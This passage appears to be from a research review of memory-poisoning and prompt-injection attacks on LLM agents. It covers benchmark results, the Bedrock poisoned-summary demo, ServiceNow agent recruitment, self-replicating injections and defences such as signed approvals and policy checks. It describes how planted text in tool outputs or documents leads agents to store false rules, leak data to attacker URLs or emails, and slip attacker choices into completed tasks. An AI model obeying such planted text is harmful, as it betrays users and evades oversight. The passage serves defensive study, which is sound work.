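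These rates are much higher than most of those in MPBench, partly because the tests differ. Yang and colleagues counted a fragment of the planted text as a success, while MPBench required an entry with the same meaning as the attacker's instruction. The software in their test also sent the memory system a record of every session, including the tool outputs, so the agent didn't have to decide to save anything. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from the record, which may explain why it dropped the planted text more often. When another model rewrote the text to get through Mem0 and affect later tasks, the storage rate rose to 77%.

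In the session where the agent first read the planted text, it carried out the attacker's goal in only 21–25% of runs. The memory system therefore often stored an instruction that the agent ignored. A developer who tested only whether the agent obeyed would miss most of these writes. The five systems differ a lot in what they do with a stored entry, and it doesn't necessarily reach the agent again.

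### Commands and plausible facts

Dash and colleagues divide planted text by how visible it is. Commands and repeated claims have a "strong signal", a pattern in the text that a detector could find. False facts, invented records and extra steps have a "weak signal" because they read like ordinary content. The remark that buyers normally cc the support desk also reads this way.

The researchers tested four prompt-injection detectors on both kinds of text, and on harmless content to measure false alarms:

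| Detector | Strong signal caught | Weak signal caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its judge, was clearly the best but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless content more often than it flagged attacks.

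The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning. They conclude that this didn't meaningfully improve detection, but that slightly understates CommandSans's improvement. Its false alarm rate fell from 45% to 8.7%, and it caught more of both the weak-signal and strong-signal attacks. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose from 18% to 47%, but it caught slightly fewer strong-signal ones and raised more false alarms. PromptArmor got slightly worse. No version of any detector caught more than 47% of the weak-signal attacks.

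Without a detector, OpenClaw saved only 8% of plausible false facts. HERMES saved 65%, so an agent like HERMES would depend much more on a filter that misses this kind of text. Nous Research says that HERMES scans new memory entries for injection patterns and data-theft attempts before accepting them. A pattern scan has the same difficulty with a false statement that looks like an ordinary note. HERMES can also ask the user to approve each entry, but this setting is off by default.

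### A poisoned summary in Amazon Bedrock

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack through the compaction channel. The team built a travel assistant on Amazon's agent-development service, Bedrock Agents. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read websites, and had a separate memory for each user.

At the end of a session, Bedrock has a language model summarise the conversation. The default prompt instructs the model to include the user's goals and the assistant's actions and never to forget any detail, but it doesn't require a source for each detail. Bedrock then adds the summary to the agent's standing instructions in later sessions. A developer can keep summaries for up to 365 days.

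In the demonstration, the attacker persuades the user to give the assistant a link. The linked page contains hidden text aimed at the summariser, so the assistant answers the user normally and the conversation shows nothing suspicious. When the session ends, the summariser includes the attacker's instructions in the summary under an invented topic. A few days later, the user books another trip. The assistant makes the booking but also sends the details to the attacker by opening a web address that contains them.

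The planted text started as a tool output and ended up in the standing instructions, which usually have the most authority. Checking the assistant's replies in the first session would not have revealed the attack, because a different model call carried it out after the conversation ended.

Unit 42 doesn't consider this a vulnerability in Bedrock itself, and it ran its test with Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional content filter, switched off. Amazon told the researchers that turning the filter on with its policy against prompt attacks provides effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that the filter and an optional check on user input can mitigate the specific attack, but its article gives no success rate with or without these defenses. The planted text was also a set of commands, which the detectors in MPBench caught much more easily than false facts.

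### Recommendation poisoning on the public web

Companies are already trying to insert advertising into the memories of AI assistants, which Microsoft (2026) calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products.

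The usual method is a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for the page summary the user expects, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Some prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools that let website owners add these buttons with little technical skill.

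This method uses the explicit-instruction channel, but the text's origin is lost even earlier than in the MPBench attacks. A link fills in the prompt, which then arrives as the user's own message, so even a model that perfectly separated user messages from tool outputs would still accept it. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can write as the user, so none of their 3,240 cases covers this method. An origin label would help only if the program recorded that a link had filled in the message.

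Microsoft counted attempts and didn't report how many assistants saved the entries or changed their recommendations. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, behaviour that people had reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer occurred. The links also came from email, so the count is weak evidence of how common the buttons are on websites in general.

In a hypothetical example from Microsoft that resembles the office manager's case, a freelancer asks which invoicing tools other freelancers recommend, and the assistant keeps naming the same service because of a memory entry the freelancer doesn't know about. Microsoft also points out that many of the websites have comment sections or forums. If an assistant has saved such a site as an authoritative source, it may give more weight to anything a stranger posts there.

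## What a poisoned memory does in later sessions

The previous section described a stored note saying that the office copies in the vendor's support desk on anything about invoicing. The note does harm only if the program puts it back into the agent's context in a later session and the agent then adds the outside address to an email.

AgentPoison, an early attack that Chen, Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, writes malicious entries directly into an agent's memory or document store. MINJA, which Dong, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, needs no direct access to the memory. The attacker sends the agent ordinary queries that lead it to save the malicious records itself. Most of the newer studies below assume only that a stranger's text reaches the agent during someone else's task. They also measure what happens after the agent has saved that text.

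### Storage, retrieval and effect

For planted text to have an effect in a later session, the agent or its software has to write it to memory, return it to the context and act on it:

$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{returned} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{returned})$$

The write rate is therefore only an upper limit on how often the attack succeeds. If an agent saves planted text in 95% of runs but rarely searches its memory, the attack may almost never work.

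Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured all three stages. Their benchmark has 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance, and uses an agent similar to OpenClaw. In the first session, the agent received the attacker's request and could save content from it in its memory, in a file or in an application. The researchers then deleted the conversation and gave the agent a harmless request in a new session. They used five models and repeated each test three times.

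On average, the agent wrote the planted content to memory in 77.4% of attempts. The content returned to the context in 86.3% of those cases, and the agent acted on it in 64.6% of the cases where it returned. Overall, the attacks succeeded 41.9% of the time.

Multiplying the three averages gives a slightly higher figure ($0.774 \times 0.863 \times 0.646 \approx 0.432$). The formula is exact for a single set of runs, but it doesn't hold for averages across models, because the models that wrote most often tended to act less often on what they had written. Two models on the shopping tasks show this clearly:

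| Model | Written | Returned | Acted on | Start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| Average of the two | 66.7% | 83.9% | 69.8% | 31.5% |

Multiplying the averages in the last row gives about 39%, well above the true average of 31.5%. Llama wrote the planted content 2.6 times as often as GLM but was less affected by it overall. A test that measured only writes would have made GLM look much safer than Llama.

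The reasons for failure also differed by stage. Explicit refusals accounted for 71.3% of failed writes. When the agent didn't retrieve stored content, it had usually never searched for it (79.4% of cases). When the agent saw the content but didn't act on it, it had most often kept to its existing decision criteria (52.7%).

Content always returned if the agent had stored it where the program loaded it automatically, but only about half the time if the agent had to search for it. This supports the suggestion by Dash and colleagues that automatic loading makes an agent easier to poison. Their own comparison could not settle the question because it involved two quite different products.

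### False facts, actions and preferences

The attacker's goal affected the success rate even more than where the content was stored. In tests by Xie and colleagues, planted content succeeded from start to finish in 73.6% of attempts to change a fact, 35.5% of attempts to change an action and 6.8% of attempts to change a preference.

In the office manager's case, a stored claim that a rival program leaked customer data is a false fact. The note about copying in the support desk changes an action, and a note that the office favours the maker's program changes a preference. Xie and colleagues argue that the agent only has to believe a false fact, whereas a planted preference has to override the criteria it already uses. The failures in the final stage fit this explanation.

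The 6.8% figure may not apply to preferences in general. The preference attacks targeted choices that already had constraints, and a stored preference has more room to affect the choice when the user gives no criteria. In the finance tasks, 41% of the preference attacks also succeeded against one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, although its results varied widely between repetitions.

### Large differences in what models save

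Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested false memories about the user. The planted text was in a document the user gave to the assistant, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code. One language model repeatedly rewrote the text to find wording that worked for many documents and false memories. It used a second model's criticism of failed attempts.

The researchers tested the later stages separately. They added the false memories to a store of harmless ones, so that they would have enough cases to measure even for a model that rarely saved false memories. Half of the later requests were related to the false memory.

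The paper's headline figure is 60–89%, which its abstract and introduction describe differently. The abstract presents it as the share of retrieved memories that led to the attacker's intended action, while the introduction presents it as the retrieval rate. The results show that the abstract is right. These are the figures for memories meant to change an agent's actions, with related requests:

| Model | Saved the false memory | Memory retrieved | Acted on after retrieval |
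|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The 60–89% range in the last column excludes attacks that failed earlier and applies only to related requests. With unrelated requests, retrieval fell to 13–18%, and the models acted on 6–17% of the memories they received.

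The models differed most in what they saved. Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved these false memories, but it acted on 60% of those the researchers showed it. Its resistance also depended on the content, and it saved 64.2% of false memories about the user's tastes, beliefs or personal details.

Pulipaka and colleagues also estimated how often the attack succeeds from start to finish, using a separate model to select the memories. For related requests, the estimates range from 3% to 66% for memories that target actions and from 41% to 74% for other memories. Multiplying Sonnet's three rates gives a result close to the 3% estimate ($0.065 \times 0.94 \times 0.60 \approx 0.037$). For unrelated requests, no model's estimate exceeded 5%.

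The write rate depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. GPT-5.5 saved almost every false memory about the user's tastes and beliefs in a set-up that imitated ChatGPT, but fewer in set-ups that imitated Claude and Gemini. In another test, a separate model decided what to save after reading the conversation but not the document. The average write rate ranged from 24% to 64%, depending on which model made that decision.

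The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on live web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. These results confirm that the problem exists in live products, but they are weak evidence of how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers chose the cases from attacks that had already worked.

### One poisoned tool output in five memory systems

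MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tracks one piece of text planted in a tool output in the first session. The agent then does between 2 and 34 more tasks, each in a new session, while the attacker does nothing further.

The main test has 93 such sequences for each memory system, covering office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Yang and colleagues checked whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal in any later session, for example by sending a particular email or transferring $10. The results with GPT-5.6-Luna were:

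| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved planted text | Later sessions affected | Runs affected at least once | Runs affected, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

Ordinary planted text therefore affected later sessions in about 15–46% of runs, and optimised text did so in 30–71%. Four of the systems had stored the text almost every time, so most of the variation arose after it was stored.

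Much of it came from what each system returns. A-MEM searches notes that can contain large parts of earlier sessions, and Memora can return a full record of an earlier session along with a short fact. Graphiti also keeps full records but returns only the facts it extracted from them. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include that text.

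The agent usually did not act on the poisoned text it retrieved. It carried out the attacker's goal in about a quarter of the sessions that retrieved the text, or a seventh with Mem0. The gap between retrieval and action can be much wider with other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned optimised text in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15%. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti returned it in 38% of sessions, and the agent acted on it in 0.3%.

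Letta had almost as few affected runs as Mem0 but nearly twice the share of affected sessions, so the attack probably kept recurring in the runs it affected.

#### How the optimised text improved

A language model optimised the text by trying different wordings on a separate set of practice tasks, using a description of the memory system. After each trial, it received feedback on whether the text had been lost during storage, had not been retrieved, or had been retrieved but had no effect. A real attacker would need to know or guess which memory system the victim used, and to build a similar practice environment.

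Optimising the text improved the attack at different stages in different systems. With Mem0, the optimised text was stored more often. With Letta, it was retrieved only slightly more often, but the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's action rose from 24% to 64%. The attack improved least with Graphiti because Graphiti returned the optimised text no more often than the original.

#### Persistence and propagation

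Yang and colleagues call it "persistence" when a later session retrieves an entry poisoned in the first session. They call it "propagation" when a later session writes the planted text into a new entry or an existing harmless one.

Suppose the office manager's agent retrieves the note about the support desk and adds the outside address to an email. The memory system then saves a record of the session, including the email. The next session may retrieve the original note, the record, or both. The record makes the practice look more established, although the record exists only because of the note.

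MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session, so planted text can't spread just by being retrieved and saved again. It can still spread when the agent repeats the text or acts on it, or when the memory system rewrites and links entries.

With ordinary planted text, 60–82% of poisoned retrievals contained only original entries, 13–32% contained both original and new entries, and 1–8% contained only new ones. Optimised text spread more. With A-MEM, 63% of poisoned retrievals included at least one new or altered entry. Deleting the original entry would not have removed the planted text from those sessions.

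#### The effect of earlier harmless memories

In the main test, the agent started with an empty memory. Yang and colleagues also ran 31 longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of task, once for each of four attacker goals. They then repeated these 124 runs after filling the memory with about 50 earlier conversations between a user and an assistant:

| Memory system | Runs affected, empty memory | Runs affected, earlier conversations | Sessions retrieving planted text, empty memory | Sessions retrieving planted text, earlier conversations |
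|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 60.5% | 45.2% | 74.4% | 44.2% |
| A-MEM | 46.8% | 31.5% | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| Letta | 37.9% | 0.0% | 55.7% | 7.9% |
| Mem0 | 32.3% | 21.8% | 38.0% | 19.4% |
| Graphiti | 25.0% | 12.9% | 13.2% | 5.3% |

Letta still stored the planted text in 96% of runs, so the change happened afterwards. Letta keeps a small core memory in the agent's context at all times and has to search for older material. Without the earlier conversations, planted text that reached the core memory stayed in the context, and its effect hardly declined even after more than 30 sessions. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories may influence what Letta promotes to the core and how it summarises new material. Planted text that didn't reach the core would have had to rank among the top five search results from its part of the store to be retrieved.

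They offer this explanation tentatively, but another of their tests fits it. When they inserted optimised text halfway through the main test's sequences, the share of affected Letta runs fell from 51% to 12%. Inserting the text there left fewer later sessions in which the attack could work, but that can't be the whole reason for the drop, since the result for Mem0 hardly changed.

Memora was more vulnerable because it could retrieve planted text that didn't match the user's request. In one traced case, a search returned 12 facts, none of which came directly from the planted text. Memora then added the full records linked to those facts, and one record contained the planted text.

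Memora's 45% also shows how small risks add up over time. The attacker's goal appeared in only 5.3% of later sessions, but each run had many of them.

The zero for Letta doesn't show that an agent becomes safe after 50 conversations. Some planted text still came back, and the earlier conversations may have been unlike a real office agent's memories. The optimisation process also started every practice run with an empty memory, so an attacker who prepared for a full one might do better.

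### Stored instructions that seem to have no effect

If a model saves a planted rule but never follows it, the model may have recognised the rule as illegitimate, or the test may not have given it a reason to act. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) provides evidence on both explanations.

The main test has four sessions. In the first, the user asks the agent to find compliance rules in the company's documents and save them. One document falsely states that the agent must forward all outgoing emails to an outside auditor. Two unrelated sessions follow. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review its saved policies and draft a project update. Leong counted a leak if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address in any session.

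Of the 29 model versions tested, seven leaked in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven others leaked less often. Newer models weren't consistently safer, since GPT-5 leaked in one of ten runs and GPT-5.1 in all ten.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the attacker's address in memory in 40, 33 and 31 of 40 runs respectively, and none of them leaked. But they hardly sent any emails, so this is weak evidence that they store the rule without obeying it. The user had asked only for a draft and hadn't supplied any project news to put in it.

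In a follow-up, Leong supplied the news and asked the agent to send the update:

| Model | Leaks when asked for a draft | Leaks when asked to send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

So the original zeros were not evidence of resistance. The follow-up used only one new prompt, which changed both the available content and the request to send, so it can't show which change mattered more.

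The wording of the saved entry seems to explain much of what remained. With GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5, the agent saved a plain instruction to forward emails in 17 runs, and 11 of those leaked. None of the other 23 runs, in which the agent had saved a warning or a note to verify the rule first, or had not saved the address, leaked. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it suggests that a model can store planted text in a form that makes it less dangerous.

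It also makes storage harder to measure. GPT-5.6-luna called the save tool in all ten runs but never saved the attacker's address. Claude Opus 4.8 saved the address in four of ten runs, each time inside a security warning. A test that counts calls to the save tool would flag GPT-5.6-luna as poisoned, and a test that searches the memory for the address would flag Opus 4.8 in those four runs.

Some of Leong's earlier findings of zero leaks came from faults in the test. In an initial trial, the malicious document was missing from the collection that the agent searched, and none of 210 runs leaked. Later, a software bug discarded the attacker's rule when the agent tried to save it. GPT-5.1 leaked in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it.

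### Harm inside a completed task

An agent can also follow a planted rule while doing the user's task well. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) gives the example of an expense report that should be paid to Northstar Travel. The agent reads an imported note with an instruction to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries, and saves this as a rule. After the note is removed, the user asks for a summary of the expense in a new session, and the agent writes a complete one that names Harbor Clearing.

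The benchmark has 288 cases, 192 of which use indirect injection. The researchers tested OpenClaw and Claude Code with two models each and ran every case three times. If the agent had saved the planted rule, they started a new session with a normal task and checked whether the result contained the attacker's choice. For indirect injection, the results were:

| Agent and model | Runs | Rule stored | Attacker's choice adopted | Share of stored rules | Share of all runs |
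|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 576 | 480 | 360 | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 576 | 432 | 330 | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 576 | 528 | 330 | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 576 | 480 | 285 | 59.4% | 49.5% |

The paper's headline range of 59–76% is the share of stored rules. The middle two rows again show that storage alone is a weak indicator of whether an attack takes effect later. Claude Code with GPT-5 stored many more rules than OpenClaw with Gemini, but both adopted the attacker's choice in 330 runs.

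These rates aren't directly comparable with MemoryDojo's, because Wang and colleagues tested one later task that concerned the planted rule, while MemoryDojo used a series of ordinary tasks, many of which gave the agent no reason to think of the attacker's goal. MemHarmBench also made storage more likely. In the first session, the user asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention and followed up once if the agent didn't save the rule. A user who only asks for a summary of a web page gives the agent less reason to save anything.

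After a rule had been stored, in an average of 55.7% of runs the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no unusual behaviour such as loops or contradictions. That is about four-fifths of the runs in which it adopted the choice. Ordinary measures of task success would therefore have missed most of the harm.

This result depends partly on how the researchers defined a completed task. They scored whether the value targeted by the attacker was correct separately from completion, so a summary with the wrong payee could count as complete if it included the amount, the status and everything else the user had asked for. A reviewer would have caught the error by comparing the payee with the original expense record, but not by only checking that every field was filled in.

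Some goals were easier to hide than others. All three outcomes occurred together in 83% of runs when the rule changed a setting in a maintenance plan, but in only 41% when it changed a threshold in safety guidance, mainly because the agent often failed to complete the task properly. Rules that made the agent waste resources caused unusual behaviour most often, in 31% of runs.

The planted rule's effect faded slowly. In a separate test with Claude Code, the researchers gave the agent the rule once, without a follow-up, and then added unrelated sessions before the final task. With GPT-5, the agent adopted the attacker's choice in 42 of 120 cases when the task came immediately and in 36 after four sessions. With Gemini, the number fell from 30 to 24. For each model, nine attacks that had worked immediately failed after the delay, but three that had failed immediately worked after it. One normal-looking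 session is therefore weak evidence that an agent has forgotten a planted rule.

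## When one agent acts on another agent's report

Planted text can also reach an agent through another agent's report. Suppose the office now uses three agents to buy software. A research agent reads the web, a reviewing agent checks the findings, and a purchasing agent pays. The comment on the review page claims that the finance team has already approved a year's licence for the maker's program. The research agent can't buy anything, but it may repeat the claim in its report. If the reviewing agent leaves the claim in, the purchasing agent, which can spend the company's money, receives a reviewed recommendation that mentions finance's approval.

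### What changes when the upstream tool is an agent

A stranger's comment doesn't look like a company's internal approval, but a line in another agent's report does, because reviewing agents are supposed to report what they have reviewed. From the text alone, the purchasing agent can't tell whether the approval came from finance, the reviewing agent's own judgement or a comment that the research agent copied.

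The receiving agent may also have permissions that the sender lacks, so an attacker can start with whichever agent is easiest to reach. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of text that spreads through teams of coding agents, points out that outsiders can reach only a small fraction of the agents in such a team. The attacker's text has to travel from agent to agent to influence the others, which may have more access and responsibility. The attacker doesn't need access to the team's internal messages. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains, the compromised agent relays the text through its normal messages.

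Models may also obey other agents more readily. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites earlier work in which models complied with malicious requests from other agents but resisted the same injection when it reached them directly.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) proposes treating one agent's message as a "bounded contribution" to another agent's work rather than an "unverified control signal". In the office's case, the purchasing agent could use the report to compare programs but would have to confirm finance's approval elsewhere.

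### How one ServiceNow agent recruited another

ServiceNow sells software for running help desks and other internal company services. Its Now Assist platform includes AI agents that can read and change a customer's records. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published an attack in which its researcher Aaron Costello used a fairly harmless agent to recruit a more powerful one.

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One agent reads and categorises support tickets, and the other can read, create and update many kinds of record. He also created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

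1. The ordinary user submitted a ticket with planted text in its description. The text asked for the contents of a ticket that this user was not allowed to open.
2. The administrator had the first agent process the new ticket, and the agent read the planted text.
3. The platform brought in the record-management agent to help with the request.
4. The contents of the restricted ticket ended up in the ordinary user's own ticket, where that user could read them.

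ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data from records to an outside address. AppOmni gives no success rates, so these tests show that recruitment can work but not how reliably.

By default, Now Assist agents act with the permissions of the user who started the interaction. The agents were confused deputies, like Hardy's compiler, and the attack didn't break any access rule because the administrator was allowed to read the restricted ticket and edit the other one.

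#### The default settings

The agents could find each other because of three defaults:

- The language model supported agent discovery, the feature that lets one agent call on another. Both of the models that customers could choose from supported it.
- ServiceNow put agents in the same team if a customer deployed them to the same channel, such as the standard chat assistant.
- ServiceNow marked each agent as discoverable when the customer published it.

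With these settings, a background program called the Orchestrator looks for a suitable agent on the team whenever a task needs one. According to AppOmni, most users don't know the Orchestrator exists, and customers often don't realise their agents share a team.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello didn't dispute this, and told The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow's position is defensible because customers can change the settings and many want agents that work together. But defaults matter most for customers who never look at them, and those customers are unlikely to read the updated documentation.

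CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow did patch a separate vulnerability AppOmni found in its AI agents, and that the company said it had no evidence of earlier exploitation. The recruitment attack isn't a known real-world incident either. MIT's AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, classes it as risk research and found no outside testing of ServiceNow's agents.

AppOmni recommends running tools that change records or send email in supervised mode, where a user reviews each action first. It also advises customers to keep turned off a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one of them does. Splitting agents into small teams, each for a single task, would have separated the ticket-reading agent from the record-management agent. The planted text could still mislead the ticket-reading agent, but the damage would be limited to what that agent's own team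 can do. Finally, AppOmni recommends monitoring agents for unusual behaviour, and it sells a product for this.

### Injected text that copies itself

In the ServiceNow attack, planted text passed through one agent to another and stopped there. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that an injection can also make each agent pass a copy of it to the next. Lee and Tiwari tested these self-replicating injections on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Tagging messages as coming from an agent was not enough to stop the spread, but it helped when combined with other defences.

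In that early work, the injection spread through direct messages between agents and didn't last beyond the session. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a version that spreads through saved files and can cross between agent frameworks.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-spreading text on an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, the personal agent described earlier, in an isolated network. An infected agent keeps the planted text in a file that it loads in every session, acts on it, and passes it to other agents in shared channels. Across 2,250 trials with five models, the overall attack success rate was 63%. The text spread through up to five agents in a row. Chains ended mostly because the models reworded the text as they passed it on. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach on the computer, stopped the attack completely. None of the public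 configurations the researchers examined enabled the controls that would have broken the cycle.

OpenAI found self-replicating injections in its own models and disclosed them in September 2026. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found them in June while OpenAI was using it to train GPT-5.6. The vulnerable models were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. In one example, an agent answering an email copied the planted text into its reply. OpenAI saw no sign of such attacks in real incidents. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, adds that the effects never went beyond simulated tool calls. OpenAI is training future models to resist these injections.

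### The 31% success rate between agents

Paul and Nandy (2026) offer a broader threat model in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, listing 14 ways to attack a system of several agents. They tested all 14 on six agents that analyse companies' financial filings. An orchestrator divides up the work, and the other agents retrieve documents, run code, analyse results, check compliance and write the output. The attacker controls some of the content the agents read, but not the agents themselves. An attack succeeds if it makes an agent act outside its permitted role, for example by leaking data, skipping a compliance check or corrupting what it sends to the next agent.

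Four of the attacks travel in messages between agents:

| What happens | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A compromised agent puts instructions in its reply | 36% |
| An agent's message imitates the format of a system message | 34% |
| A very long reply pushes the receiver's own instructions out of its context | 28% |
| Planted text makes an agent delegate work outside the planned route | 26% |

The paper's figure of 31% for injection between agents is the average of these four rates. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 versions of each attack and revised the ones that failed in early rounds. They tried every attack on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported only the highest of the three rates. No single model could therefore have averaged more than 31%, and each may have averaged much less. An attacker who kept adapting the text to a particular target might still exceed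 31%.

It is also unclear where these attacks started. Under the threat model, the attacker controls only outside content, but some of the attacks begin with an agent that is already compromised. If the trials also began that way, the 31% rate doesn't account for the difficulty of compromising that agent. Text planted in tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts in the same system. An attack that required both steps would succeed about 13% of the time ($0.43 \times 0.31 \approx 0.13$), if the two rates can be multiplied at all.

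Paul and Nandy then added four defences, one at a time. Restricting each agent to the tools for its role left the rate between agents at 31%. That is plausible, because an agent can skip a check or pass on a false approval without using a forbidden tool. A filter on every message entering or leaving an agent also left the rate at exactly 31%. This result is harder to understand, and the paper doesn't explain it.

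Signing messages had by far the largest effect, cutting the rate to 2.8%. Each message carried a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that had contributed to it, and receivers set aside anything unsigned. Paul and Nandy argue that injected instructions can't forge a valid signature. This protects against fake messages from outside the system, but not against a report that a legitimate agent bases on planted text, because the system will sign that report like any other. The contribution record might have helped in such cases, but the study didn't test it separately from the signature.

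With all four defences together, the paper reports that success across the 14 attacks fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Its own results for the four categories of attack don't quite support the second number. Weighted by the number of attacks in each category, they give:

$$\frac{3 \times 3.8 + 4 \times 4.6 + 4 \times 1.2 + 3 \times 3.4}{14} = 3.2\%$$

The difference is small, but it is another reason not to rely on the exact figures.

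### A test of signed approvals and policy checks

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what a signature can do when the reviewing agent is compromised. In their system, a Supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order, a Researcher gathers information, a Validator decides whether to approve the action, and an Executor carries it out. The Researcher and Validator use Gemma 4 31B, while the Supervisor uses no model. The researchers could see whether an action changed anything because the Executor works on a database with details of 1,000 public emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company.

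There were 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and the researchers ran the full set three times for each main condition. In the undefended version, the Executor did whatever the Validator approved. In the defended version, an approval also had to pass two checks:

$$\text{execute} \iff \text{approved} \ \land\ \text{valid token} \ \land\ \text{allowed by policy}$$

The token is a short code computed from the details of the approval and a secret key. It can be used only once, for one task and a stated range of data. If someone changes the details without knowing the key, the code no longer matches. The policy check is an ordinary program that looks up whether the proposed action is allowed on that data. It never reads the documents or the Validator's reasoning.

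The paper tests two attacks. In the first, a routine that approved everything and held the secret key replaced the Validator. The paper labels this memory poisoning, but the routine didn't call a language model, so the attack didn't need injected text to influence one. In the second, the Researcher agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the Validator read the Researcher's summary without being told the source.

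| Attack | Token and policy checks | Unsafe tasks executed | Safe tasks blocked | Unsafe tasks the Validator approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |

When the Validator was compromised, all unsafe tasks went through without the checks, but none did once the checks were added. The last column shows that the Validator was just as compromised in both cases. The checks stopped the unsafe tasks because the system no longer depended on the Validator's judgement.

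The 100% doesn't measure how easily an attacker could compromise a reviewing agent, because the researchers built the compromise into the test. The 0% was also close to guaranteed at first, since the policy used the same labels that the researchers later used to score the results. They therefore repeated the test with a handwritten list of allowed actions that didn't use the labels, and again no unsafe task ran. That is better evidence, although the same group wrote the tasks and the list, and the list happened to agree with the labels on all 60 tasks. A company with thousands of kinds of action would probably find it much harder to write a list that was neither too loose nor too strict.

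#### What a signature proves

To find out which check mattered, the researchers ran the compromised Validator against each one separately. This test covered the 60 tasks only once:

| Checks before execution | Unsafe tasks executed |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token made no difference because the attacker had the key and could produce a valid token for any action. A valid token shows that someone with the key issued the approval and that nobody has altered it since, but the Validator may not have checked the task properly, and the company may not allow the action.

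An attacker may not need to steal the key. If a comment on a web page persuades the office's reviewing agent that finance has approved the purchase, the agent will issue a genuine approval, and its software will sign it. The result for the purchasing agent is the same as in the experiment.

Signatures are still useful against an attacker who doesn't have the key and can't mislead anyone who does. They stop outsiders from forging approvals and stop anyone from reusing one task's approval for another. Safin and colleagues didn't measure these benefits and left weaker attackers to future work. Their result doesn't directly contradict the 2.8% that Paul and Nandy report for signed messages, because the two studies assume different attackers.

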